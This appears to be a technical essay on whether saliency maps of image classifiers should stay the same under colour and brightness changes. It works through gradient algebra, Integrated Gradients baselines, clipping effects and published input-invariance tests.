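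People sometimes deliberately encode evidence in an image's colour. *Vision-language classification of Torsades de Pointes risk from pseudo-coloured ECG images* (2026) describes heart traces that researchers coloured to help a model detect the risk of a dangerous rhythm. The colouring raised the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of classification quality that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers, by 0.126. One model, tested without task-specific training and with a prompt that mentioned only colour, correctly labelled 972 coloured traces as negative but labelled every colourless trace as positive. Removing the saturation from such an image leaves everything in the same place but removes evidence the model needs.

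How much a colour change affects a model can depend heavily on its training. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) compares models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. On one set of tasks, the ordinary model succeeded 81.2% of the time in colour and never in greyscale. A model trained with simple data augmentation to cope with changes in lighting succeeded 79.4% of the time in colour and 80.1% in greyscale. Premise 3 is close to true for the second model, but only because that model has largely stopped using colour. These models are not classifiers, so the results are little evidence of how often classifiers behave this way.

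### An apple with two cues

Imagine a simple model that recognises apples from two cues. The colour cue $c$ measures how red the smooth side of the fruit is, and the shape cue $s$ measures how well the outline and stalk match those of an apple. The model's score is the larger of the two:

$$S = \max(c, s)$$

For a photograph of a red apple, the colour and shape cues are both 0.8, so the score is 0.8. A hue shift turns the apple green and cuts the colour cue to 0.1. The shape cue and the score stay at 0.8, and the label, the top class and the exact output are unchanged.

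The evidence has changed, though. Before the shift, removing either cue alone would not have affected the score. Afterwards, removing shape would lower the score to 0.1. Shapley values quantify this change. A cue's share is the average amount it raises the score when the cues are added one at a time, in both orders, starting from a score of zero.

| | Before the hue shift | After the hue shift |
|---|---|---|
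| Colour cue | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Shape cue | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Score | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Score without the colour cue | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Score without the shape cue | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Colour's share of the score | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Shape's share of the score | 0.40 | 0.75 |

A correct map should therefore mark the side of the apple and the outline equally before the shift, and almost only the outline afterwards. This doesn't depend on using Shapley values. Before the shift, the two cues have equal values and play interchangeable roles, so any even-handed method must score them equally. They are no longer interchangeable after the shift, so a map that stayed the same would be wrong for at least one of the photographs.

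Shape was sufficient both before and after the shift, so one could object that the model's real reason never changed. But colour was also sufficient before the shift, and nothing in the model favoured shape over colour.

The apple model meets the conditions of Tětková and Hansen and of Daroya and colleagues, because the label and the prediction stay the same. It fails the condition of Crabbé and van der Schaar. Suppose leaves hide half of another red apple, reducing its shape cue to 0.3. The hue shift lowers its score from 0.8 to 0.3. Testing the model on the first apple alone would not reveal that it uses colour, but testing it on many images would.

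The example also shows a limit of the greyscale experiments. If greyscale cuts the colour cue and leaves the shape cue at 0.8, the model keeps its full accuracy on apples like the first one, and a researcher might conclude that it doesn't rely on colour. But accuracy in greyscale only measures whether a model can classify images without colour, not how much it uses colour when it is available.

Real networks have the components needed for such a switch. Kihara and colleagues found that many channels in the earliest layers of their ResNet-34 respond differently when the hue changes, although the network still classifies most greyscale photographs correctly. These results are consistent with a network that uses overlapping cues, but they don't prove it, since later layers might discard the colour information.

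The clearest evidence that a model can keep its answer but change its reasons for it comes from text. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a two-part model to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. One part selected about 20% of the words and the other saw only those words, so the researchers could see what evidence the model used without relying on an attribution method. They then replaced some words with near-synonyms, searching for versions that kept the model's answer but changed its selection as much as possible. When they could alter 10% of the words, 31.8% of the sentences had a version whose selected words did not overlap with the original selection, even with synonyms counted as the same word. This rose to 50.5% when they could alter 20% of the words.

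Ju and colleagues conclude that an unchanged prediction is only weak evidence of unchanged reasoning. With two possible answers, even a model that reasoned at random would repeat its answer half the time. That part of their argument is weaker for ImageNet, where a random guess among 1,000 classes would rarely match. A model could still switch between two good cues, however many classes there are. They also searched for the worst case, so the percentages don't measure how often an ordinary change in brightness has this effect.

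### Where the evidence is and what it is

A saliency map shows where in the image the evidence for the model's output is, but not what that evidence is. If a map marks the side of an apple, the model may have responded to its redness, gloss or smooth texture.

The two kinds of explanation should respond differently to a hue shift. If the shift turns a red apple green, "because of the side of the apple" can still be true, but "because it is red" becomes false.

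Crabbé and van der Schaar draw a similar distinction between saliency maps and concept-based explanations, which list the human concepts, such as stripes or wheels, that a model's internal values indicate. They expect a symmetry to move the map with the image but leave the list of concepts the same, because a symmetry does not change the information in the image. A hue shift that turns red into green does change that information and should remove "red" from the list, so it is not a symmetry in their sense for any model or explanation that takes colour into account.

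Even "because it is red" can refer either to the colour in the picture or to the colour that such objects usually have. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tests this difference with probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal values. After the researchers converted pictures of unusually coloured objects to greyscale, the probes could no longer recover the colours shown in the originals, but they could still recover the objects' usual colours well above chance. A network may therefore represent a grey apple as typically red because of its shape or texture, and this inferred redness may remain after a hue shift removes the visible red.

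This distinction also affects pixel-level methods. They give each pixel separate scores for red, green and blue, which partly indicate what mattered. A hue shift of 120° moves each value into another channel, so it would be odd to expect the three scores to stay in their original channels. Once the scores are merged into one per pixel, the map indicates only where the evidence was, so expecting it to stay the same is more reasonable.

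For the same reason, a map can stay the same when the evidence behind the score changes. If the colour and shape cues in the apple model came from the same pixels, the map could look the same before and after the shift, even though the score depended on both cues before it and only on shape afterwards. The map would correctly show where the evidence was, but a reader would be wrong to take it as proof that the model's reasoning had not changed.

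### The case for testing small, everyday changes

Defenders of the expectation can accept the two-cue apple and still consider the test fair. The apple disproves a universal rule, but researchers usually report averages over hundreds of photographs. Suppose the evidence switches completely in 5% of the pairs, and a perfect attribution method gives a correlation of 0 for those and 1 for the rest. Its average would still be 0.95, so if a real method averages 0.4, rare switches cannot explain the result.

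They can also choose tasks in which colour is incidental. A cup can be any colour, and Lengyel points out that lighting changes the values a camera records without changing the object. Measurements support this choice for most everyday objects. When Burgert and colleagues disrupted shape and texture and left only colour, their classifiers lost nearly all their accuracy. Their network relied more on local shape than on colour for 94.2% of the ImageNet classes. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.90 between CLIP's vectors for an image and its greyscale copy, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Removing all colour is an extreme edit, so a slight change in saturation should have much less effect.

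Comparing several methods on the same pair of photographs makes the test fairer still. The change in the model's evidence is the same whichever method describes it, so if one map hardly changes and another changes completely, the model alone can't account for the difference. The methods may be measuring different things, as Gradients and Integrated Gradients do, or one of them may be wrong. The comparison doesn't show which method is wrong, since a method that ignores the model would also produce steady maps.

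This defence is convincing for small changes, but it has limits. Lengyel notes that people adapt easily to different lighting, whereas networks need a lot of training data to cope with the change from day to night. A change that is ordinary for a person may therefore be large for a model. Some experiments also use much larger changes. Tětková and Hansen's brightness setting runs from −95 to 95. Adding 95 to every channel would turn the brownish orange example pixel, (200, 100, 50), into a pale (255, 195, 145), with the red value clipped at 255.

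Training on the same edits, as Daroya and colleagues do, only partly helps. It trains the model to label the edited photograph correctly, which the apple model would do without changing how it uses its cues. Ju and colleagues suggest testing explanations on models that resist small perturbations and excluding predictions with low confidence. Both precautions make a change of evidence less likely, but neither rules it out, since the apple model is equally confident about both photographs.

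### When the expectation holds

For a single pair of images, a correct map should stay the same when the model uses the same parts of the image, to the same degree, in both. The label and the top class cannot establish this, but three conditions together do:

- The model gives the same score to every image and its recoloured copy, not just to one pair.
- The colour change acts on each pixel separately and can be undone, so no clipping has occurred.
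- The map shows only where the evidence is, with the three channel scores merged into one.

Under the first two conditions, painting over a patch must change the score by the same amount in the original and the copy, provided the paint colour for the copy is altered in the same way as the rest of the image. The patch therefore matters equally in both images. An attribution method may still return different maps, for example because it multiplies by the pixel values, but that difference comes from the method, not the model.

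A model that is only nearly invariant offers no such guarantee. Crabbé and van der Schaar tracked one during training and found that its predictions stayed almost invariant to rotations and reflections, while its gradients lost their equivariance. For such models, the explanation at best tends to stay the same. It is reasonable to expect this when the colour change is small, the task doesn't depend on colour, and both the top class and its score barely change. A large change in the map is then evidence against the attribution method, though the model may still have switched cues on any one photograph.

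## What a colour-invariant model implies for its saliency map

If a model gives exactly the same output for every photograph and its recoloured copy, the chain rule determines how its gradients at the two images are related. Most pixel-level maps depend on those gradients. Few real classifiers are exactly invariant, but the calculation shows how much a map can change because of the attribution method alone.

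A colour change turns the image $x$ into $y = Ax + b$. The matrix $A$ has three rows and three columns and acts on the red, green and blue values of each pixel, while $b$ is a colour added to every pixel. Multiplying the brightness by 1.5 means that $A$ multiplies each channel by 1.5 and $b$ is zero. Adding 20 to each channel means that $A$ does nothing and $b$ is (20, 20, 20). The hue rotation and the blend with grey both have a matrix $A$ and no added colour. The model is invariant if

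$$f(Ax+b) = f(x) \quad \text{for every image } x$$

Some simple designs make a model's output invariant to a colour change. If the model first subtracts the photograph's average value from every channel, adding a constant to the photograph doesn't affect the output. Dividing by the average does the same for a brightness factor, and converting the photograph to greyscale does it for saturation. For hue, Lengyel and colleagues built a network that applies each first-layer filter in three versions, 120° apart in hue, and keeps only the largest of the three responses at the end.

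### The chain rule

Nudging one channel value $x_i$ of the original also nudges the copy, by an amount that depends on $A$. The two outputs have to stay equal during the nudge, so their rates of change are equal too:

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j A_{ji}\,\frac{\partial f(y)}{\partial y_j}$$

In matrix form, $\nabla f(x) = A^\top \nabla f(y)$, where $\nabla f$ is the gradient and $A^\top$ is $A$ with its rows and columns exchanged. If $A$ has an inverse, this gives

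$$\nabla f(y) = (A^{-1})^\top\, \nabla f(x)$$

The gradient at the recoloured image is therefore the inverse transpose of $A$ times the original gradient. The added colour $b$ doesn't appear, because adding a constant doesn't affect a rate of change.

The rule requires that the colour change leave the output the same for $x$ and for all the images near it. The apple with two cues does not meet this condition, although the hue shift doesn't change its own score. The function $f$ must also be the output that the map explains. A colour change that raises all the class scores by the same amount leaves the probabilities the same, but if that amount varies from image to image, the gradients of the scores don't follow the rule.

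### Adding, multiplying and turning the hue

Suppose, for example, that the gradient at a brownish orange pixel (200, 100, 50) is (2, 1, −1), so more red or green raises the score and more blue lowers it. Input×Gradient then gives the channels 400, 100 and −50, which add up to 450.

| Colour change | Pixel | Gradient | Norm of the gradient | Largest absolute value | Input×Gradient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
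| None | (200, 100, 50) | (2, 1, −1) | 2.45 | 2 | (400, 100, −50) | 450 |
| Halve the brightness | (100, 50, 25) | (4, 2, −2) | 4.90 | 4 | (400, 100, −50) | 450 |
| Turn the hue by 120° | (50, 200, 100) | (−1, 2, 1) | 2.45 | 2 | (−50, 400, 100) | 450 |
| Turn the hue by 60°, rotation | (133, 183, 33) | (0.33, 2.33, −0.67) | 2.45 | 2.33 | (44, 428, −22) | 450 |
| Turn the hue by 60°, HSV | (150, 200, 50) | (−1, 3, 0) | 3.16 | 3 | (−150, 600, 0) | 450 |
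| Add 20 to each channel | (220, 120, 70) | (2, 1, −1) | 2.45 | 2 | (440, 120, −70) | 490 |

In a colour-invariant model, halving the brightness doubles the gradient, because a one-unit change in the original becomes a half-unit change in the darker copy but has the same effect on the score. In general, multiplying the brightness by a factor divides the gradient by that factor at every pixel. The two heatmaps therefore have a correlation of 1 and look the same once software rescales each to its own maximum. In Input×Gradient, the factor cancels out.

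Rotating the hue rotates the gradient in the same way, because the inverse transpose of a rotation is the rotation itself. This preserves the norm of the gradient at each pixel, but at most angles it changes the largest absolute channel value. At 60° that value rises from 2 to 2.33 for this pixel, and at other pixels it may fall. A map that merges the channels by their largest absolute value can therefore change even when the model is perfectly invariant. The HSV version of the shift also changes the norm, because its matrix depends on the order of the pixel's three channels and at 60° is not a rotation.

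The sum of Input×Gradient over the channels survives all of these changes except the added constant. For one pixel, writing $x$ and $y$ for its old and new colours and $\nabla f$ for the three gradient values there,

$$y\cdot\nabla f(y) = (Ax+b)\cdot(A^{-1})^\top\nabla f(x) = x\cdot\nabla f(x) + b\cdot\nabla f(y)$$

With no added colour, the last term is zero and the pixel's importance doesn't change. With 20 added to each channel, the last term is 20 × (2 + 1 − 1) = 40, which accounts for the rise from 450 to 490. The importance of a pixel with a gradient of (2, −1, −1) would stay the same, and that of a pixel with a gradient of (−2, −1, 1) would fall by 40, so the map's pattern changes, not just its scale. Crabbé and van der Schaar mention an earlier experiment with real networks in which constant shifts had this kind of effect.

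Only the signed sum has this property. For the example pixel, the sum of absolute values falls from 550 to 494 after the 60° rotation.

### What invariance demands of the gradients themselves

If adding the same constant to every pixel value never changes a model's score, its gradient values add up to zero over the whole image, because their sum is the rate at which the score changes as that constant grows. The gradient values at the example pixel add up to 2, so those at all the other pixels must add up to −2. Adding 20 to every pixel value therefore shifts importance between pixels in the Input×Gradient map without changing the map's total.

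If small changes in the brightness factor don't affect a model's output, its Input×Gradient map sums to zero. Even when the model recognises a dog in a photograph with complete confidence, the map contains as much negative importance as positive. A viewer who takes the total as the strength of the evidence would conclude that there was no evidence for the dog.

Invariance to saturation is more restrictive still. Repeatedly blending a photograph half and half with its greyscale copy brings it as close to that copy as we like. If a continuous model's score never changes during this blending, the model must give the photograph and its greyscale copy the same score, so it cannot use colour at all. Its gradient at every pixel is proportional to the grey weights (0.299, 0.587, 0.114), which rules out the gradient (2, 1, −1). Blending leaves the model's gradient unchanged.

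### Integrated Gradients and a baseline that moves

Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, so its result depends on whether the baseline changes too. Let $d$ be the difference between a pixel's colour and its baseline colour. If the same colour change acts on both, $d$ becomes $Ad$ and the constant $b$ cancels. The chain rule applies to each gradient along the line from baseline to image, and the sum over channels stays the same for the same reason as before.

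Attribution theory has an axiom for the simplest colour changes, called Affine Scale Invariance. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) explains that an importance score should be the same whether the input is in Celsius or Fahrenheit, because the zero point and units of a feature are arbitrary. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), the axiom requires the scores to stay the same when we convert the input and the baseline together and adjust the model to accept the new units. An invariant model needs no adjustment, so the axiom applies directly to a brightness change. It covers multiplying and adding within a channel, but not hue or saturation changes, which mix channels.

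A black baseline stays black under a brightness factor, a hue shift or a saturation change, but not when the experimenter adds 20 to every channel. If the experimenter brightens the photograph this way and keeps the black baseline, the map will be the one the original would have had against a baseline 20 units darker than black. To keep the map the same, the experimenter would have to brighten the baseline as well.

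The black baseline therefore guarantees the same total at each pixel when hue or saturation changes. Brightness is more complicated, because a useful model can ignore brightness factors only down to some minimum brightness, and the line from the baseline to the image passes through darker images than that. Repeatedly halving any photograph's pixel values brings it arbitrarily close to black, so a continuous model that ignored halving at every brightness would give every photograph the same score as a black image.

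Suppose a model scores a photograph by the share of its light that comes from the dog:

$$f(u,v) = \frac{u}{\max(1,\,u+v)}$$

Here $u$ is the brightness of the dog and $v$ that of the lawn. With $u = 60$ and $v = 40$, the score is 0.6, and halving both leaves it unchanged. Input×Gradient gives the dog 0.24 and the lawn −0.24 in both cases. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives 1.71 and −1.11 before the halving, and 1.54 and −0.94 after it. The line from black to the darker photograph has a shorter stretch above the minimum brightness, so less gradient accumulates there. In models of this kind, halving the brightness subtracts 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) times the Input×Gradient value from each Integrated Gradients score.

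Many networks are not invariant when brightness is multiplied by a factor, but still keep the same top class. If a network's only nonlinearities are ReLUs and it adds no constants inside its layers, multiplying the pixel values by 1.5 multiplies every score by 1.5. This changes the probabilities but not the ranking of the classes. The gradient stays the same, and Input×Gradient is multiplied by 1.5 at every pixel. For such networks, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same map as Input×Gradient. The map therefore keeps its pattern here too, although the rules for how each method's map scales differ from those for an invariant model.

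Software can also change the baseline without anyone noticing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a zero in a network's normalised input represents the average colour of the training images, which for ImageNet is a uniform grey, rather than black. Input×Gradient computed on normalised values therefore measures importance relative to that grey. If the average is 120 in each channel, the example pixel has an importance of 210 instead of 450, and halving the brightness lowers it to −30, which makes the pixel count as evidence against the class.

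### Pixels in the baseline's colour

Integrated Gradients gives no importance to a pixel that has exactly the baseline's colour, because the difference $x_i - x'_i$ is zero whatever the gradient is. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show this with a photograph of a killer whale, where the map for a black baseline leaves out the black parts of the whale. A baseline of another colour leaves out the pixels of that colour instead.

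In medical images, a black baseline can hide what a doctor needs to see. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for photographs of skin because black is strongly associated with melanoma, a skin cancer. A dark lesion would differ so little from the baseline that it would get almost no importance.

Input×Gradient gives a black pixel a value of zero whatever its gradient, which also explains part of the trouble with added constants. If the pixel's gradient is (2, 1, −1), adding 20 to each channel raises its value from zero to 40, though an invariant model uses the pixel no more than before.

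A baseline is supposed to represent absence, and an absent feature should get no credit. That doesn't justify the zero for a black fin, because the fin is present in the image and a network may well use it to recognise the whale. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) makes the general point that black or grey patches look empty to people but carry information for a network trained on photographs, so what counts as empty depends on the model.

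### Choosing another baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the map can account for the whole score. They also want it to contain no signal, because a deliberately perturbed photograph could score near zero and still leave traces in the map. A black image and an image of random noise both qualify, though the team found that black may show edges more cleanly. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) rejects the rule about scores, which fails for models that output the coordinates of a box around an object. It allows any image as a baseline, depending on what the user wants to compare. That is reasonable, since changing the baseline from black to grey changes what the map measures, but it doesn't settle which of these maps should stay the same when the image's colours change.

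Sturmfels and colleagues describe several alternative baselines. A blurred copy of the photograph removes detail and keeps the overall colours. The "maximum distance" baseline replaces each channel value with whichever end of the allowed range is further from it. Random noise can be spread evenly over all colours or centred on the photograph. The table shows which baselines change in the same way as the photograph when no values clip. For random baselines, the table refers to the average over many draws.

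| Baseline | Multiply brightness | Add a constant | Turn the hue by 120° | Blend with grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed mid-grey | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Blurred copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum distance | No | No | Yes | No |
| Noise spread over all colours | No | No | Yes | No |
| Noise centred on the photograph | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The blurred copy passes every test because blurring only averages neighbouring pixels, and brightening before averaging gives the same result as brightening after. It also keeps the line between baseline and image away from black, which removes the complication with brightness factors. The maximum distance baseline does badly. A red value of 200 has a baseline of 0, but halving the value to 100 changes its baseline to 255.

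A steadier baseline is not necessarily better. Sturmfels and colleagues warn that a blurred baseline favours fine detail, because blurring barely changes pixels that resemble their neighbours. The middle of a smooth red apple would get almost no importance, even if the model relied on it heavily.

Another remedy is to average over many baselines. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion and colleagues, 2019) uses images from a dataset as baselines, so that no single colour is unimportant by definition. On ImageNet photographs, this method marked black pixels that Integrated Gradients had missed. Sturmfels and colleagues note that it needs more samples before the values settle. It is also unaffected by a colour change only if the dataset contains recoloured images in the right proportions.

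Experiments differ on how much the choice of baseline matters. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-18, using DiffID, a faithfulness score based on inserting and deleting pixels. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested its own variant of the method with single-colour baselines and found much smaller differences, with four evaluation scores varying by at most 0.7% on one network and 4% on another. However, using a random colour for each image made the maps about a hundred times less stable on the second network, but not on the first.

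Averages like these can also hide failures on only some photographs. A black baseline may do well on average across 500 images and still produce a saliency map that leaves out the whale.

Sturmfels and colleagues did not find one best baseline either. In their removal tests on 1,000 photographs, baselines drawn from the training data and uniform noise did well, but the blurred baseline did particularly well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. A baseline's score on such a test therefore depends partly on whether it represents missing pixels the same way the test does.

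### Crabbé and van der Schaar's scores and guarantees

Crabbé and van der Schaar give general measures of how well a map respects a model's invariance. For a set $G$ of edits $t$, they average the similarity between maps over all the edits:

$$\mathrm{Inv}(e,x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t\in G}\cos\big(e(t(x)),\,e(x)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{Equiv}(e,x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t\in G}\cos\big(e(t(x)),\,t(e(x))\big)$$

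Here $|G|$ is the number of edits, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when one map is a positive multiple of the other. The invariance score compares the new map with the old one. The equivariance score, which they use for saliency maps, compares the new map with the old map with the same edit applied. Neither depends on a map's overall scale, so halving the brightness would not lower either score for the Gradients method.

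Under a hue shift, the two scores can differ widely. For the example gradient and the three turns of 0°, 120° and 240°, the equivariance score is 1, but the invariance score is only 0.22 because the values have moved to other channels. If a researcher adds the channels together before scoring, the sum is 2 each time and the invariance score is 1. Anyone who expects a map to be invariant to hue therefore has to say whether and how the channels are merged.

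Crabbé and van der Schaar prove the chain-rule result for edits that only multiply the image by a matrix, so the Gradients method is equivariant when that matrix is a rotation or reflection. They guarantee equivariance for Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients under stricter conditions. The edit must only move values to new positions, as shifting the picture does, and must leave the baseline unchanged. The same guarantee covers methods that replace one value at a time with its baseline value and record the drop in the output.

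A hue shift of 120° meets the first condition because it only moves each value to another channel, and any grey baseline meets the second. A 60° shift does not meet the first condition. For the example pixel, Input×Gradient then has a cosine similarity of only 0.90 with its own rotated values, although the sum is still 450. The results for an added constant, sums over the channels, the table of baselines and brightness near black rest only on the calculations given here, not on their theorems.

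Crabbé and van der Schaar shifted heart traces and pictures of clothes, rotated and reflected photographs, and reordered the atoms of molecules, the points of three-dimensional shapes and the words of film reviews. Where the model was exactly invariant, methods with a fixed zero baseline kept their equivariance, as the theorems predict. GradientSHAP, whose baseline is random, did not. In five of its worst cases with pictures of clothes, the cosine similarity between the expected map and the actual one was between 0.06 and 0.21. These results support the theory's conditions, but because the experiments did not change colours, they give little evidence of how often colour changes cause such failures in practice.

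### Why nearly invariant is not enough

The chain rule needs the outputs to be exactly equal. Suppose a model's score depends on a channel value $v$, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the following way:

$$f(v) = 0.9 + 0.001\,\sin(1000\,v)$$

The score stays between 0.899 and 0.901, so $v$ has practically no effect on it. But the score's slope is $\cos(1000\,v)$, which ranges from −1 to 1. Raising $v$ by 0.0031, less than one step of an 8-bit image, can change the slope from 1 to −1. If the ripple is zero at the starting value of $v$, the score is the same before and after.

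Input×Gradient has the same problem as Gradients here. Integrated Gradients does better, because the gradient's ups and downs nearly cancel along the line from the baseline. With a single input, the attribution equals the change in the score, so the ripple can add at most 0.002. But with thousands of inputs, this limit applies only to the total, and large errors at individual pixels can offset one another.

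A limit on how fast the slope can change would rule out such ripples. If the outputs for the original and the copy never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ along a line, and the slope of that difference changes at a rate of at most $K$, then that slope can be no larger than $\sqrt{2\varepsilon K}$. For the ripple, with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $K = 1000$, the limit is 1.41, and the ripple's actual slope of 1 is within it. ReLU networks have no such $K$, because their slope can jump at a single point.

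Crabbé and van der Schaar found the same pattern in trained networks. The network whose gradients lost their equivariance during training was designed to strongly favour invariance to rotations and reflections, but not to enforce it. They also replaced the pooling layer that made another network exactly invariant to shifts, then trained the new version on shifted images. It became almost invariant, but its saliency maps lost much of their equivariance. On another set of photographs, tested with quarter turns and reflections, a nearly invariant network had average equivariance scores of 0.87 for Integrated Gradients and 0.81 for GradientSHAP.

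These experiments don't show that tiny ripples were the cause. The authors also measure a model's invariance by the cosine similarity between its two lists of probabilities, which is a lenient test. The brightened dog's probability falls from 0.87 to 0.59, but the similarity is still 0.92. Some networks that count as almost invariant may therefore have changed their outputs more than that label suggests. Either way, the authors warn against assuming that a small loss of invariance in the model means a small loss in the map.

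Training with random colour changes produces this kind of model. Lengyel and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-18 to recognise flowers and then varied the hue of the test photographs. Its accuracy fell from 66.8% on the original photographs to an average of 13.4% across the hue shifts. After training with random colour changes, the two figures were 68.8% and 68.4%. The second network looks invariant to hue, but accuracy depends only on whether the top class is right, so it is not evidence that the gradients at two differently coloured copies of a flower are related as the chain rule requires for an invariant model.

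### What clipping does to the rule

Multiplying the example pixel by 1.5 clips its red value at 255, so the operation is no longer of the form $Ax + b$. Raising the original red value from 200 to 201 doesn't change the copy, so the copy's score can't change. If the model is still invariant, the original's score can't change either, so its gradient for red must be zero, not 2 as in the example. At the copy, the rule no longer determines the gradient for red, so the two maps can differ there without any fault in the attribution method.

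Clipping also affects hue shifts by rotation. In *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024) rotated the hue of images by various angles, moved any colours that fell outside the RGB cube back into it, and then rotated the hue back. Unless the angle was a multiple of 120°, the restored images differed from the originals by more than 7% on average. They avoided this problem by shifting the hue in HSL (also called HLS), where the error was negligible. HSL does not solve the problem for saturation, which their method caps at its maximum, so two colours that differed only in saturation can become the same.

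Hue shifts in HSV never clip, so they are the safest of the usual colour changes for testing the rule. Under a hue shift, the rule holds at every pixel except those where two channels are equal before or after the shift, because the formula for the shift changes at those pixels and its slope can jump.

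## Do saliency maps follow raw pixel values?

A greyscale picture looks the same whether its file stores black as 0 and white as 1, or black as −1 and white as 0. A network can learn to classify either kind of file equally well. If the saliency map depends on the kind of file, part of the map comes from how the file stores brightness rather than from anything the network learned.

### One picture stored in two ways

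Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, introduced a test of whether saliency maps follow raw pixel values. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel value and adjusted the network to compensate. The original and adjusted networks both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly.

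The adjustment affects only the first layer. Each unit there computes $z = w^\top x + b$, where $w$ contains its weights and the bias $b$ is a learned constant. Adding $m$ to every image changes the weighted sum by $w^\top m$, so subtracting that amount from the bias cancels the change:

$$b' = b - w^\top m, \qquad w^\top(x+m) + b' = w^\top x + b$$

All later layers receive the same values as before, so the outputs are the same too.

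Suppose a unit has two inputs. One is a pixel in a pen stroke, with a value of 0.8 and a weight of 2. The other is a black background pixel, with a value of 0 and a weight of −1. With a bias of −0.5, $z$ is 1.6 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.1. After the shift, the pixel values are −0.2 and −1, and $w^\top m$ is −2 + 1 = −1, so the new bias is 0.5. The unit now computes −0.4 + 1 + 0.5, which is again 1.1. In the table, $z$ is the score being explained.

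| | Black is 0, white is 1 | Black is −1, white is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values (stroke, background) | 0.8, 0 | −0.2, −1 |
| Bias | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Gradients | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |
| Input×Gradient | 1.6, 0 | −0.4, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 1.6, 0 | 1.6, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | 1.6, 0 | −0.4, 1 |

Input×Gradient gives all the importance to the stroke in one encoding and most of it to the background in the other, although the picture and the score are the same.

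Kindermans and colleagues propose that every saliency method satisfy input invariance, meaning its maps should be exactly as sensitive to a transformation of the input as the model is. The shift and the adjustment together leave the model's outputs unchanged, so the maps should not change either.

### Results for each method and reference point

Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet passed the test. PatternNet uses the training images to estimate how each input varies with a unit's output. None of these methods multiplies by the pixel values, and the adjustment does not change the weights.

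Input×Gradient failed. For methods that measure importance against a reference point, the result depended on that point. Integrated Gradients passed with a black baseline, defined as the lowest pixel value in the dataset, because that value shifts from 0 to −1 along with the images. It failed with a baseline of zeros, which does not shift.

Deep Taylor Decomposition sends the score back through the network layer by layer, using a reference point for each unit. It failed the test with zeros as the reference, which makes it the same as LRP. It passed with PatternAttribution, which derives the reference from the covariance between inputs and outputs in the training data. Adding a constant to every image doesn't change that covariance. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, got the same result as the method used to make the maps.

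The shift doesn't have to be the same at every pixel. In further tests, Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern to all the images, then a drawing of a cat, and adjusted the biases to match each time.

| Method and reference point | Same constant everywhere | Checkered pattern | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | Map changes | Map changes | Map changes |
| Integrated Gradients, zeros | Map changes | Map changes | Map changes |
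| Integrated Gradients, black | Map stays the same | Map changes | Map changes |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, zeros (LRP) | Map changes | Map changes | Map changes |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternAttribution | Map stays the same | Map stays the same | Map stays the same |

They designed the cat shift to produce a particular map. If $\hat s$ is the importance they want a pixel to have, the shift is

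$$m = \frac{\hat s}{\partial f/\partial x} - x$$

For a pixel with a value of 0.8 and a gradient of 2, a desired importance of 1 requires a shift of 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, because Input×Gradient then returns 0.5 × 2 = 1. The shift was kept between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. With these shifts, every method in the table except PatternAttribution showed a cat as the explanation for a digit.

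A person would notice the cat. Kindermans and colleagues worry more about audio and text, where nobody can check a map at a glance.

### Is the comparison fair?

Because $f_2(x) = f_1(x-m)$, the two networks return the same output for corresponding images but generally return different outputs for the same array of numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom of implementation invariance requires identical maps only from networks that return the same output for every input, so a method can satisfy that axiom and still fail this test.

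Integrated Gradients compares the digit with a baseline of zeros, which is a black image in the original encoding and a white image in the shifted one. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, calls the comparison unfair because the black baseline shifts with the data and the baseline of zeros does not. When Tan shifted the zeros by the same constant as the images, Integrated Gradients produced the original map again.

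The axiom of affine scale invariance predicts this result, since the image and the baseline shift together. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves that the family of path methods that includes Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) demonstrates it with house prices in New Taipei City. With the average house as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gave each feature of a house exactly the same importance whether or not the data were normalised.

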